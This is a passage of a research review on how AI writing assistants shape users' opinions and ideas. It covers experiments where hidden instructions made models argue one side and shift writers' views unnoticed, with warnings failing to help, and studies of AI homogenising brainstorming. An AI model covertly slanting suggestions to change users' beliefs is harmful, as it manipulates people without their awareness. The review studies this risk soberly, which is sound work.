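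The essays on self-driving cars fit this explanation. One student listed several arguments on each side before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5-mini's revision made that conclusion more forceful by cutting most of the objections and calling continued deployment "the responsible course".

The measures differ too. An essay arguing that money matters up to a point takes a position, but a judge who has to choose between "for", "against" and "neutral" will probably call it neutral. Readers could also find the same essay very confident. The 4.5-point increase in extremity is an average, so some of the political paragraphs may well have moved towards the middle.

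### Two readings of approval

Someone who mildly supports a proposal might approve an AI draft that strongly supports it. The draft may express what the writer meant but could not phrase, or the writer may have settled for a similar view because the draft was well written and close enough.

Writers' comments on their choices support the idea that the draft expressed their meaning better. So do readers' ratings, because the drafts raised perceived confidence most for writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident. The increase was 18.3 points for writers near the bottom of the range and 2.6 for those near the top. We would expect this pattern if some writers had firm opinions but a hesitant style. Some of the difference would appear by chance, however, because a paragraph that happened to receive unusually low ratings will tend to look worse than its replacement.

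Another of Röttger and colleagues' results suggests that the drafts didn't generally express what writers meant. They compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident the writer was, and found that AI assistance made readers less accurate. If the drafts had expressed what writers meant, readers should have become more accurate. The reranking test is further evidence, since drafts closer to the writer's likely position were less popular, but it isn't decisive because those drafts also seemed less clear and less confident.

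People may settle for a view close to their own if they don't notice the difference or don't mind it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. In some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. People missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. They had little reason to care about the answers, though. Wu cites earlier experiments in which researchers reversed people's stated moral and political attitudes, and participants noticed a third to a half of the changes. Writers who had just listed their own reasons for a political opinion might notice even more.

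People can also see that a draft is wrong and still keep most of it. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) were almost always dissatisfied with the first AI draft, but they often made only incremental edits and were satisfied with the final text. Some changed their approach when the researchers rewarded originality, which suggests that people edit lightly partly because they have little to gain from doing more.

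Higher stakes might therefore make writers more careful, but careful professionals also submit text that differs from what their colleagues write. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for a major machine learning conference that forbade AI-generated reviews and let senior colleagues see reviewers' names. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written review and one that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews had slightly higher scores (4.43 on average, compared with 4.13) and criticised unclear writing less than half as often. Nobody knows whether the reviewers agreed with the AI-generated reviews they submitted. Reviewers who rely on AI may also have different standards from those who don't.

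None of these studies tracked what writers believed after approving a draft. Röttger and colleagues recorded each writer's agreement with the proposition before the model produced anything, but did not report asking again afterwards. Abdulhai and colleagues asked writers about satisfaction, creativity and voice, but not whether they thought money leads to happiness. They infer that the neutral essays failed to convey people's real opinions, but have no separate record of those opinions to check this against.

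A second rating a week later would help. If a writer who began at 60 still answers 60 after approving a paragraph that readers place at 75, the writer probably settled for a text that overstated their view. If the answer is now 75, the draft may have changed the writer's mind, or helped them work out a view that the first rating captured badly. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need a comparison group that wrote about the same proposition without AI, since writing an argument can itself make an opinion clearer or firmer. Bhat and colleagues cite experiments with writing assistants that did measure opinions afterwards, and in some of them opinions had changed.

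## Whether writing with a biased assistant changes the writer's opinions

In a 2023 experiment about social media, Jakesch and colleagues were the first to show that a language model favouring one side can shift both what people write about a public issue and what they say about it afterwards.

### The 2023 experiment on social media

The researchers asked 1,506 adults in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly gave 508 people an assistant set up to argue that it is good and 491 an assistant set up to argue that it is bad, while 507 wrote alone. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The software inserted a hidden instruction before each writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or bad. In early trials, the model still followed the writer's opinion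 whenever the writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With this reminder, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

A separate group of 500 people judged the essays sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the positive assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which would mean a rise from 28% of sentences to about 44%. The critical assistant had an almost equal effect in the opposite direction.

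The model wrote some of those sentences, so the essays could have leaned towards the assistant's side without anyone changing their mind. People who finished quickly leaned furthest, which suggests that some accepted the model's text to save effort. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On a numerical scale, the positive assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These shifts were less than half as large as the shift in the essays, which was about 0.5. A randomly chosen person from the positive-assistant group would have a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen person from the unaided group about 56% of the time,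 compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask people for their opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. Because people were randomly assigned to groups, the difference between the groups is still good evidence of an effect. At the end of the study, they were asked what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant seems to have affected these recollections too, by about 0.14 standard deviations.

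### Two experiments on five political topics

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect again on 2,582 people in two experiments. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting data so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Dolan (2026) describes the two designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

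In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardized tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another had an assistant, built on GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to help disguise the purpose.

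On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. The average would move about that far if half the people moved one point, for example from "not sure" to the next answer in favour.

The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by leading them to work the biased viewpoints into their own writing. That is plausible, but the list differed from the assistant in other ways. People read the list once, before they started writing, whereas the suggestions responded to what they typed and kept appearing until shortly before the survey. The comparison better supports the more modest conclusion of an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, that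 the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the assistant's influence.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking (extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock). The assistant, now built on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," the assistant completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

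Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and this time the researchers could compare each person's answer with the one they had given weeks earlier. People who wrote without the assistant did not shift, so writing an argument can't by itself explain the change.

Together the experiments extend the result from one topic to six and from GPT-3 to two later models. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so the replication is not independent.

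### What writers noticed

Few people thought the assistant was slanted. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. According to Science News, about three quarters of the assisted writers in the later experiments also described the suggestions this way.

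People may have noticed more than these answers indicate, because the question combined two qualities. Someone could recognise that every suggestion favoured one side and still find each one reasonable. The answers about influence are easier to interpret. In 2023, about 34% of people who shared the assistant's opinion said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't. Dolan reports that most participants in the 2026 experiments also denied any influence.

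### Warnings before and after

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted significantly less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Telling people about the slant should help if they are influenced because they don't notice it, and the researchers had expected it to, partly because similar measures had worked against misinformation.

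The experiment split 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the information didn't "reliably reduce" the influence, a more cautious claim than saying it had no effect. Still, an experiment of this size should have detected the effect of a warning strong enough to solve the problem.

The warnings may have failed because, like the ones about AI drafts, they did not identify any particular sentence. A warned writer who checks the suggestion about cruel and unusual punishment will find a familiar argument that reasonable people accept, and may well keep it.

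Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, distinguishes spotting a bad suggestion from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted. He compares the failed warnings to a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, in which a computer praised people playing a guessing game. Some were told repeatedly that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played, but they still felt better about themselves and rated their performance higher than people who received neutral feedback. The comparison is suggestive, but enjoying praise is quite different from changing one's opinion about fracking.

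Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings might have to appear alongside the suggestions, as people read them. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. That would at least leave a record of what he thought first, but neither experiment tested this practice.

### Three explanations from older psychology

The 2026 experiments were not designed to show why opinions changed. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations, all from earlier research on people who argue for a position.

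*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people are motivated to reduce it. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of a person who strongly objects to the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. Similarly, a critic of standardized tests who has just written a paragraph praising them might ease the discomfort by deciding that tests have their merits. On this account, people who already agreed with the assistant have no conflict to resolve, and the people who shift most should be those who disagreed with it, cared about the issue and still wrote what it suggested.

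Psychologists usually test whether dissonance changes writers' opinions by asking students to write in favour of a policy they oppose. They remind some students that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to write. Students who had no choice can blame the instruction, so they should feel less dissonance and change their opinions less. A classic 1983 experiment found a very large difference between the groups, but each group had only ten students.

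Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 participants, most of whom wrote about raising tuition fees. Students who were reminded that they could refuse felt much freer to do so, but their support for the policy afterwards averaged 2.60 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.66 for students who had simply been told to write. Support was higher among the students who chose to argue for the policy than among students who wrote about something neutral.

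Writing an argument can shift opinions without AI, but the result that should have shown dissonance to be the cause did not appear. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, one of the researchers, says that the difference between people who wrote the argument and people who wrote a neutral essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. His colleague David Vaidis questions whether this kind of experiment gives strong evidence for dissonance. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* continues the debate by looking for evidence outside the laboratory, in research on military conscription and fraternity hazing.

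*Self-perception* requires no discomfort. Daryl Bem argued that people partly learn their own attitudes by observing what they do, as an outsider would. Someone with no firm view on fracking might reread their own mostly critical essay and conclude that they oppose it. This should work best on people whose opinions are weak or vague, and it could strengthen a mild opinion that already matched the assistant's. It also fits the odd 2023 result about recollections, since people who infer an opinion from their essay have no reason to think it is new. But people who change their minds for other reasons may also misremember what they used to think.

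In *biased scanning*, a person who has to argue for one side searches memory for points in its favour, and those points are then the easiest to recall when someone asks for an opinion. The idea comes from the persuasion research of the 1950s and 1960s. Vaidis and colleagues note that dissonance researchers borrowed their essay task from the same research. A biased writing assistant would do part of the searching by suggesting points for one side. If this is how the influence works, writers' opinions could shift even if they accept none of the suggested text, and the shift should fade as they recall other arguments.

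Biased scanning is also the simplest explanation for why warnings failed. Writers who know the assistant is biased can attribute a one-sided essay to it, which should weaken both dissonance and self-perception, but knowing this doesn't make the suggested arguments harder to remember. This evidence is only indirect, however, because writers who felt in control may have considered the essay their own despite the warning.

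### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could give everyone the same biased assistant and randomly vary one more thing. The three explanations predict different results:

| What the researchers change | Dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead writers to blame any discomfort on something else, such as a stuffy room | Smaller shift | Same shift | Same shift |
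| Convince writers that the essay reflects the assistant's view and not theirs | Smaller shift | Smaller shift | Same shift |
| Ask writers to list points for the other side before the survey | Little change | Little change | Smaller shift |

Researchers could also test whether discomfort causes the shift in the AI experiments by altering people's mood before they write. If it does, the writer's mood should affect the size of the shift. In *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*, participants gave their opinions on a proposed four-year degree. A week later, they watched film clips chosen to influence their mood and were then asked to write in favour of the proposal.

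Several processes may have contributed, including two more ordinary ones. Some writers may have met an argument that was new to them and found it convincing, and others may have deferred to a system they considered knowledgeable. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that convincing arguments fully explain the assistant's influence, because essays leaned towards its side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should be gradual. But the first sentence could already contain the model's words, so this pattern shows little about when the writer's own opinion changed. The researchers also found few signs in participants' comments that they felt obliged to follow the suggestions.

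### Writers who accepted nothing

In the experiment on standardized testing, about 30% of the people who had an assistant accepted none of its text, but Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci takes this to mean that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions.

This evidence is weaker than the main result. Like the heavy users in the experiment on money and happiness, these writers selected themselves, so they may have differed from the unaided group from the start.

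The most obvious difference between the people who accepted nothing and the unaided group would make a shift harder to find. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing would have included more critics of standardized testing than the unaided group, and on average would have started out further from the assistant's position. But other differences could have the opposite effect. Strong supporters of testing, for example, may have had plenty to say and needed no help. Knowing people's earlier opinions, as in the second experiment, removes some of this uncertainty, but it can't show how these people would have changed if they had written alone.

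People who accept none of the suggested text may still use the suggestions. Interviews by Bhat and colleagues showed that people put a suggested idea in their own words or build an argument against it. Some of those who accepted nothing could therefore have written essays that leaned towards the assistant's side, and then inferred their opinions from what they had written. To find out whether reading the suggestions is enough to change opinions, researchers could show everyone the same suggestions and disable the accept key for a random half. They would also need to check how many of the suggested ideas still appeared in the essays.

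### Whether people told the researchers what they wanted to hear

Participants sometimes guess what an experiment is about and answer accordingly. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what their study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most thought it was about attitudes to social media or how people use writing assistants. The researchers also avoided asking the main opinion question straight after the writing task.

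The failure of the warnings is further evidence against this explanation. People who hear that an assistant is biased can guess that the researchers hope they will resist it. If they were trying to please the researchers, they should have shifted less than people who weren't warned, but they didn't. A few participants in each group may still have answered strategically, which could account for part of an average shift as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The larger shift in the 2026 experiment on testing would be harder to explain this way.

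### How much the shift matters

Participants were all surveyed soon after writing, so these studies don't show whether the new opinions lasted. In the ethics section of the 2023 paper, Jakesch and colleagues described the shift as probably temporary and no greater than people ordinarily experience from advertising. Naaman, who worked on both papers, has since told Science News that to flip a single election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania."

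The two statements are compatible, since a small effect on each person can add up when millions use the same model. But to change an election, the shift would have to last until polling day and affect how people vote. An answer about fracking a few minutes after writing an essay is weak evidence of either.

### Assistants without a planted bias

In every experiment so far in which a writing assistant shifted opinions, the researchers had told it which side to take. Bhat and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an opinionated assistant is an extreme case that makes the process easier to observe, and that supposedly neutral models also have political and moral biases. Any assistant also has to suggest some arguments and leave out others.

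These are good reasons for studying a biased assistant, but they don't show that an ordinary one changes opinions. Without the hidden reminder, the model in the 2023 experiment tended to continue in whatever direction the writer was already going. An ordinary assistant that does the same could strengthen people's existing opinions more often than it reverses them.

The closest test of unmodified models is a chat experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,523 people in the United States to support or oppose policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly decided whether a person would first discuss it with a model for three minutes. They instructed some models to argue for one side. They told others only to stay on topic and behave naturally, but had chosen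 the ones whose survey answers leaned furthest in each direction.

The models instructed to argue moved people's positions by 10.6 percentage points more than the models that behaved naturally. The researchers found no effect from the natural models. The odds ratio for moving towards the model's side was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17), and the interval excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance to consider meaningful.

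The study was well designed, but its null result may have more to do with the conversations than with the people, who can hardly shift towards a slant they don't encounter. Natural conversations ended on the side the researchers expected only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when the model had been told to argue. A model that leans one way in a survey apparently doesn't push that way consistently when it chats about the same topic. Aldahoul and colleagues also examined 883 political questions that people had put to ChatGPT, and language-model judges classed 80.8% of its original answers as neutral.

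Writing tools may differ from chat. The IssueBench tests showed that a model can write consistently one-sided texts on many political issues without being told to take sides. Someone who uses such a model to write about one of those issues would see a slant that nobody deliberately added and, unlike someone in a chat, would also be composing an argument. A direct test would have some people write about one of those issues with an unmodified assistant and others write alone, then compare how the two groups' opinions changed.

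Jakesch and colleagues accept that most assistants will be less opinionated than theirs, but argue that their experiment could also underestimate the influence of such assistants because people will use them repeatedly. A small effect could accumulate over hundreds of emails and documents. It could also stop growing once a person has seen the assistant's usual arguments, or cancel out if the person uses several tools that lean in different directions. An experiment with a single writing session can't show which of these happens.

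## Brainstorming with a model, and thinking without it afterwards

People who brainstorm with a language model are asking it for ideas, so we should expect some of its ideas to end up on their lists. The model's ideas may also affect what else people think of, and some of that effect may last after the chat ends.

Someone looking for new uses for an old car tyre might, working alone, think of a swing, then a planter, then a bumper for a boat dock. If a chatbot first suggests a brightly painted planter, the person's next ideas may be a painted flower stand and a herb garden made of three tyres. The person came up with both, but they resemble the chatbot's suggestion, and the person may never think of the dock bumper.

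### How one idea steers the next

*Anchoring* means starting from whatever comes first and not moving far enough away from it. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines *fixation* as reliance on a dominant way of picturing a problem or a familiar route to a solution. People who have seen an example often reuse its features in their own work. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which people using the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or no aid, and frequently imitated elements of the AI images. Google Image Search also supplies examples, so seeing pictures can't be the whole explanation.

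De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe fixation on a model's ideas as a two-step process. First, the model's suggestions cluster around typical answers, especially if the people whose ratings help to train it prefer familiar ideas. Then, when a person reads those suggestions, they dominate the person's search of memory and make other ideas harder to think of. For example, reading "planter" brings other garden objects to mind and makes it harder to think of boat docks. Psychologists see a similar effect when they give people part of a list they have learned and those people find the rest harder to recall.

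Deciding to be more original may not help much. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people and a model were told to list short ideas first, then make them bolder and more distinct. The instructions made the model's ideas within a session much more varied but had essentially no effect on people's.

Effort also matters. Once a usable idea is on the screen, looking for another takes work and may turn up something worse. Someone who stops there may still be able to think of alternatives but have decided not to look for them. Rewarding originality should reduce this kind of narrowing, just as it led some people to edit AI drafts more boldly.

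Examples from other people have similar effects. De Freitas and colleagues report that design contests produce better work on average, but less original work, when entrants can see the leading submissions. A language model is unusual in that it can supply similar examples to millions of people who never see each other's work.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Researchers usually compare people's ideas with each other's rather than with the model's. If many people drift towards the same suggestions from the model, their ideas should become more alike.

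Early experiments mostly found that people who wrote with AI did adopt its ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more similar to each other than those by people who wrote alone. Each writer therefore has a reason to use the model, even if the overall range of stories narrows.

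Meincke and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed another team's data on people who had used ChatGPT for everyday problems such as choosing a gift. In the most extreme result that *AI and jobs* (2025) reports from such a reanalysis, only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas for toy designs were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. An idea was unique if it did not overlap in meaning with another, so the percentages depend on how much similarity counts as overlap. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) notes that the original tasks were designed to measure individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas.

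*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants and estimates that working with generative AI reduces the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that as more people adopt the same system, individual quality improves but collective diversity declines.

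A narrower range of finished stories doesn't necessarily mean people's thinking has narrowed. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, one group had to let the model do everything from the first idea to the final edit, and could only approve or reject the results. A second group thought up and outlined the story alone before the model drafted and edited it. A third worked with the model throughout.

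On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between a story and the rest of its group was 0.78 when the model led, 0.74 when the student and model shared the work, 0.71 when the student supplied the idea and outline, and 0.65 when students wrote alone. The 0.78 mostly reflects how similar the model's own stories are, since the researchers had told those students not to contribute ideas. The 0.71 is more surprising because those students came up with their own stories. Their genres were at least as varied as when they wrote alone, so the extra similarity probably came from the model's drafting. However, everyone wrote the unaided story on the first day, before the others, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

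### Separating the idea from its wording

Dong and Yakura (2026) separated ideas from wording more cleanly in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, in the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___." One group wrote alone. A second group first received five complete metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group had to write their own metaphor before the model suggested ways to complete the explanation.

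Among native English speakers, the average similarity between a metaphor and the rest of its group was 0.421 for people working alone, 0.457 for those who received ideas from the model, and 0.426 for those who received help only with the explanation. These differences are small, and only the people who received ideas differed reliably from those who worked alone. Non-native speakers working alone wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers did, with an average similarity of 0.398, but their metaphors also became more alike when the model supplied ideas, at 0.451.

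When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the texts of people who had received help only with explaining were also more alike than those of people who wrote alone. They conclude that this kind of help preserves ideas but makes their expression more uniform. But the model was suggesting why a class felt like a particular thing, and a reason is part of the idea as well as its wording. Some of the similarity may therefore come from reasons the model supplied for the writers' own metaphors.

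Independent readers rated the metaphors without knowing which involved AI. Model-supplied ideas made native speakers' metaphors more novel and surprising on average. For non-native speakers, the average did not rise significantly, and only the lowest-rated metaphors improved. This fits the first step of De Freitas and colleagues' account, since a typical suggestion improves a weak idea more than a strong one. Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors imitating each participant's background. Even the most varied set was only about three quarters as diverse as the metaphors people wrote alone.

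### An experiment in which AI ideas widened the range

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect on diversity. The researchers recruited 844 volunteers, many through a newsletter for creative professionals, and asked them for creative uses of a tyre, a shoe, a bottle, a table or a pair of trousers. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. In the control condition, all six examples came from people. In the other conditions, ChatGPT 3.5 had generated a few or many of them, and the researchers labelled these as AI ideas for only some participants.

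Each new human idea became an example for the next participants in the same condition, in chains of 20 responses. This let the researchers follow how ideas changed as people built on earlier ones.

Ideas were more varied when people saw many AI examples than when they saw only human ones. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), the difference was 0.31 when the examples were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. Seeing a few AI examples made little difference to variety. A scoring program trained on human ratings found no change in how creative the ideas were. In the human-only chains, ideas grew more alike as people saw and built on each other's, but this didn't happen when people saw many AI examples.

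The result fits the research on fixation better than it first appears. Everyone in this experiment saw examples, whereas Dong and Yakura compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw none. The human-only groups apparently fixated on each other's ideas, and the AI examples interrupted this by introducing ideas from outside the chain. Similarly, a chatbot's list of ideas might help a committee that has spent an hour on one proposal but narrow the thinking of someone who hasn't started.

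Participants also had a different kind of contact with AI, which Ashkinaze and colleagues call "passive exposure". They saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones, and did not ask for them or discuss them with a chatbot. The AI ideas could still influence individuals. When the ideas were labeled, people's answers tended to resemble them more for the harder objects, though this pattern is tentative because there were only five objects.

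### Letting the model rewrite an idea or ask about it

The preregistered experiment in *Partnering with Generative AI* tested whether the division of work between person and model matters. The researchers recruited 502 people in the UK and analysed data from 486. Each participant had to think of a new use for a feature of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. Four specialists from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas.

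In the "model-led" condition, people typed an idea of up to ten words, and GPT-4.1 rewrote and expanded it. In two "human-led" conditions, people developed the idea themselves, while the model made suggestions in one and offered analogies and asked questions in the other. A fourth group could chat freely with the model, and a fifth had no AI.

| | Quality rating | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
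|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Model rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Model makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Rewriting produced the best-rated ideas but also the least diverse ones. Questions improved quality somewhat less, but they kept diversity high and left people feeling more ownership of their ideas than rewriting did. The specialists scored originality and usefulness separately, but the published quality rating averages the two, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten ideas were more original or just more useful.

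The researchers also compared each person's first idea with the final version. This is better evidence of movement than a comparison between groups, because it starts from the person's own idea. Ideas the model rewrote moved towards the centre of the group's original ideas, while ideas developed through questions moved away from it. Of 20 randomly sampled people whose ideas the model had rewritten, 18 accepted the new version without elaborating on it.

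Brainstorming can count as "human-led" even when some of the ideas came from the model. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. The model mentioned that the cameras can work in low light and infrared. That fact changed the direction of the idea, and the participant developed a plan to use the cameras for detecting threats. This is also a reversal of influence by the definition used throughout, though it required a good deal of thought.

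In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products to sell to students, all with the same 15-word limit for their first idea. Questions again led to better ideas than no AI, and to more diverse ideas than a single rewrite. In a new condition, the model still did most of the work but offered several alternatives over a number of steps. These ideas were not significantly less diverse than those developed through questions, but people felt much less ownership of them. Giving people a choice between directions can apparently preserve variety without making them feel that the idea is theirs.

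Contrary to most earlier results, free chat did not reduce diversity in the first experiment either. The researchers suggest that some people strayed from the task, which would make their ideas more varied but not more useful.

### Whether it helps to think first

If a model's suggestions interfere with a person's search of memory, people who write down some ideas before seeing the suggestions should be less affected. *Timing Matters* (2025) tested this with 60 people, who had to find supporting points for claims such as one linking daytime sleepiness to health problems. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas first.

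People who started alone ended up with ideas that overlapped less with the model's (0.648 compared with 0.899). They also felt more confident about their creativity. They listed more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), though not quite significantly more. The variety within each person's list did not differ significantly.

The difference in overlap probably exaggerates the benefit. The people who started alone came up with at least three ideas before seeing anything from the model, so those ideas couldn't have copied it. The score also combines an idea's similarity to every suggestion the person received, so someone who requests more suggestions will tend to score higher even if each one has the same influence. A stricter test would compare only the ideas people added after the model became available.

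Thinking first also takes time, which people don't always have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents that differed in reliability and point of view, and either 10 or 30 minutes to reach a reasoned decision on a civic question. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

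People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but those who started alone did better when they had 30. The extra time substantially improved the essays of people who started alone but hardly helped those who had the chatbot from the start, who also remembered less of the documents when they had 30 minutes. The people who started with the chatbot may have settled on an answer early and spent the remaining time refining it, as people do when they anchor on a first idea. Asking the model first may still be the better choice for someone with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting.

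Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so people may not be able to tell which order works better for them.

Coming up with an idea before turning to the model doesn't seem to be enough to preserve variety if the model can then replace that idea. In the experiment on car features, people had to supply an idea before the model rewrote it, and the results still converged. Dong and Yakura's participants kept their variety when the model could not change the metaphor itself.

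### What may be left when the model is gone

Using a model could change a person's later thinking in three ways. They may *keep the model's ideas*, and propose the painted planter again next month. They may *lose practice* in finding ideas, because the model did the searching. Or they may *learn from good examples*, as an apprentice does by studying skilled work.

Repeating the same task without the model is a good test of whether people remember its ideas, since anyone who remembers the planter it suggested can use it again. A new task tells researchers more about lost practice and learning, because remembering the planter is little help in thinking of ideas for shoes. But lost practice and learning have opposite effects, so finding no change could mean that neither happened or that they cancelled out.

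In one experiment in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), 460 people had two minutes per object to list creative uses for three everyday objects. Some worked alone, some saw seven uses generated by GPT-4o, and others saw seven general strategies for finding uses. Everyone then played a video game for a minute before thinking of uses for a fourth object without help.

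People who had seen ready-made ideas were not significantly less original on the fourth object than people who had worked alone throughout. Seeing those ideas hadn't raised their scores either, even though the model's ideas had scored almost half a point higher than theirs on a five-point scale. They found the final task easier. People who had seen strategies did worse than those who had worked alone, and their ideas were less varied, both within each person's list and across the group.

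That difference makes sense if people kept part of what the model had given them. A strategy such as combining the object with something else works for both a tyre and a shoe, whereas a use for a tyre rarely works for a shoe. Remembering the same strategy would lead different people towards similar answers even without the model. Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the strategies took longer to read and apply. The test also came only one minute later, so it is weak evidence of what people would do the following week.

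In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for *shelf*, *log* and *worm*. Those who had been given the answers to earlier problems later did about as well unaided as people who had received no help, so missing three problems' worth of practice evidently did little harm. Those who had been given associated words as hints, which were meant to encourage thinking, were later 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the group without help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). No form of assistance in either experiment improved later unaided work.

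*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), a longer study, followed 61 students through a seven-day experiment and tested them again 30 days after it ended. ChatGPT raised the students' creative performance while they used it, but when they worked without it on the seventh day and at the follow-up, their scores returned to baseline. Their ideas, however, remained more alike. The paper concludes that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but the return to baseline suggests that the students had neither lost their ability nor learned much. The lasting similarity could mean that they had kept some of ChatGPT's ideas or its way of approaching the tasks, though with only 61 students, it could easily be due to chance.

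### Brain activity and lost practice

The best-known claim that AI use weakens later thinking comes from Kosmyna and colleagues' 2025 study of essay writing, which measured electrical brain activity in 54 people. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that participants who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their work and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers introduced the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement.

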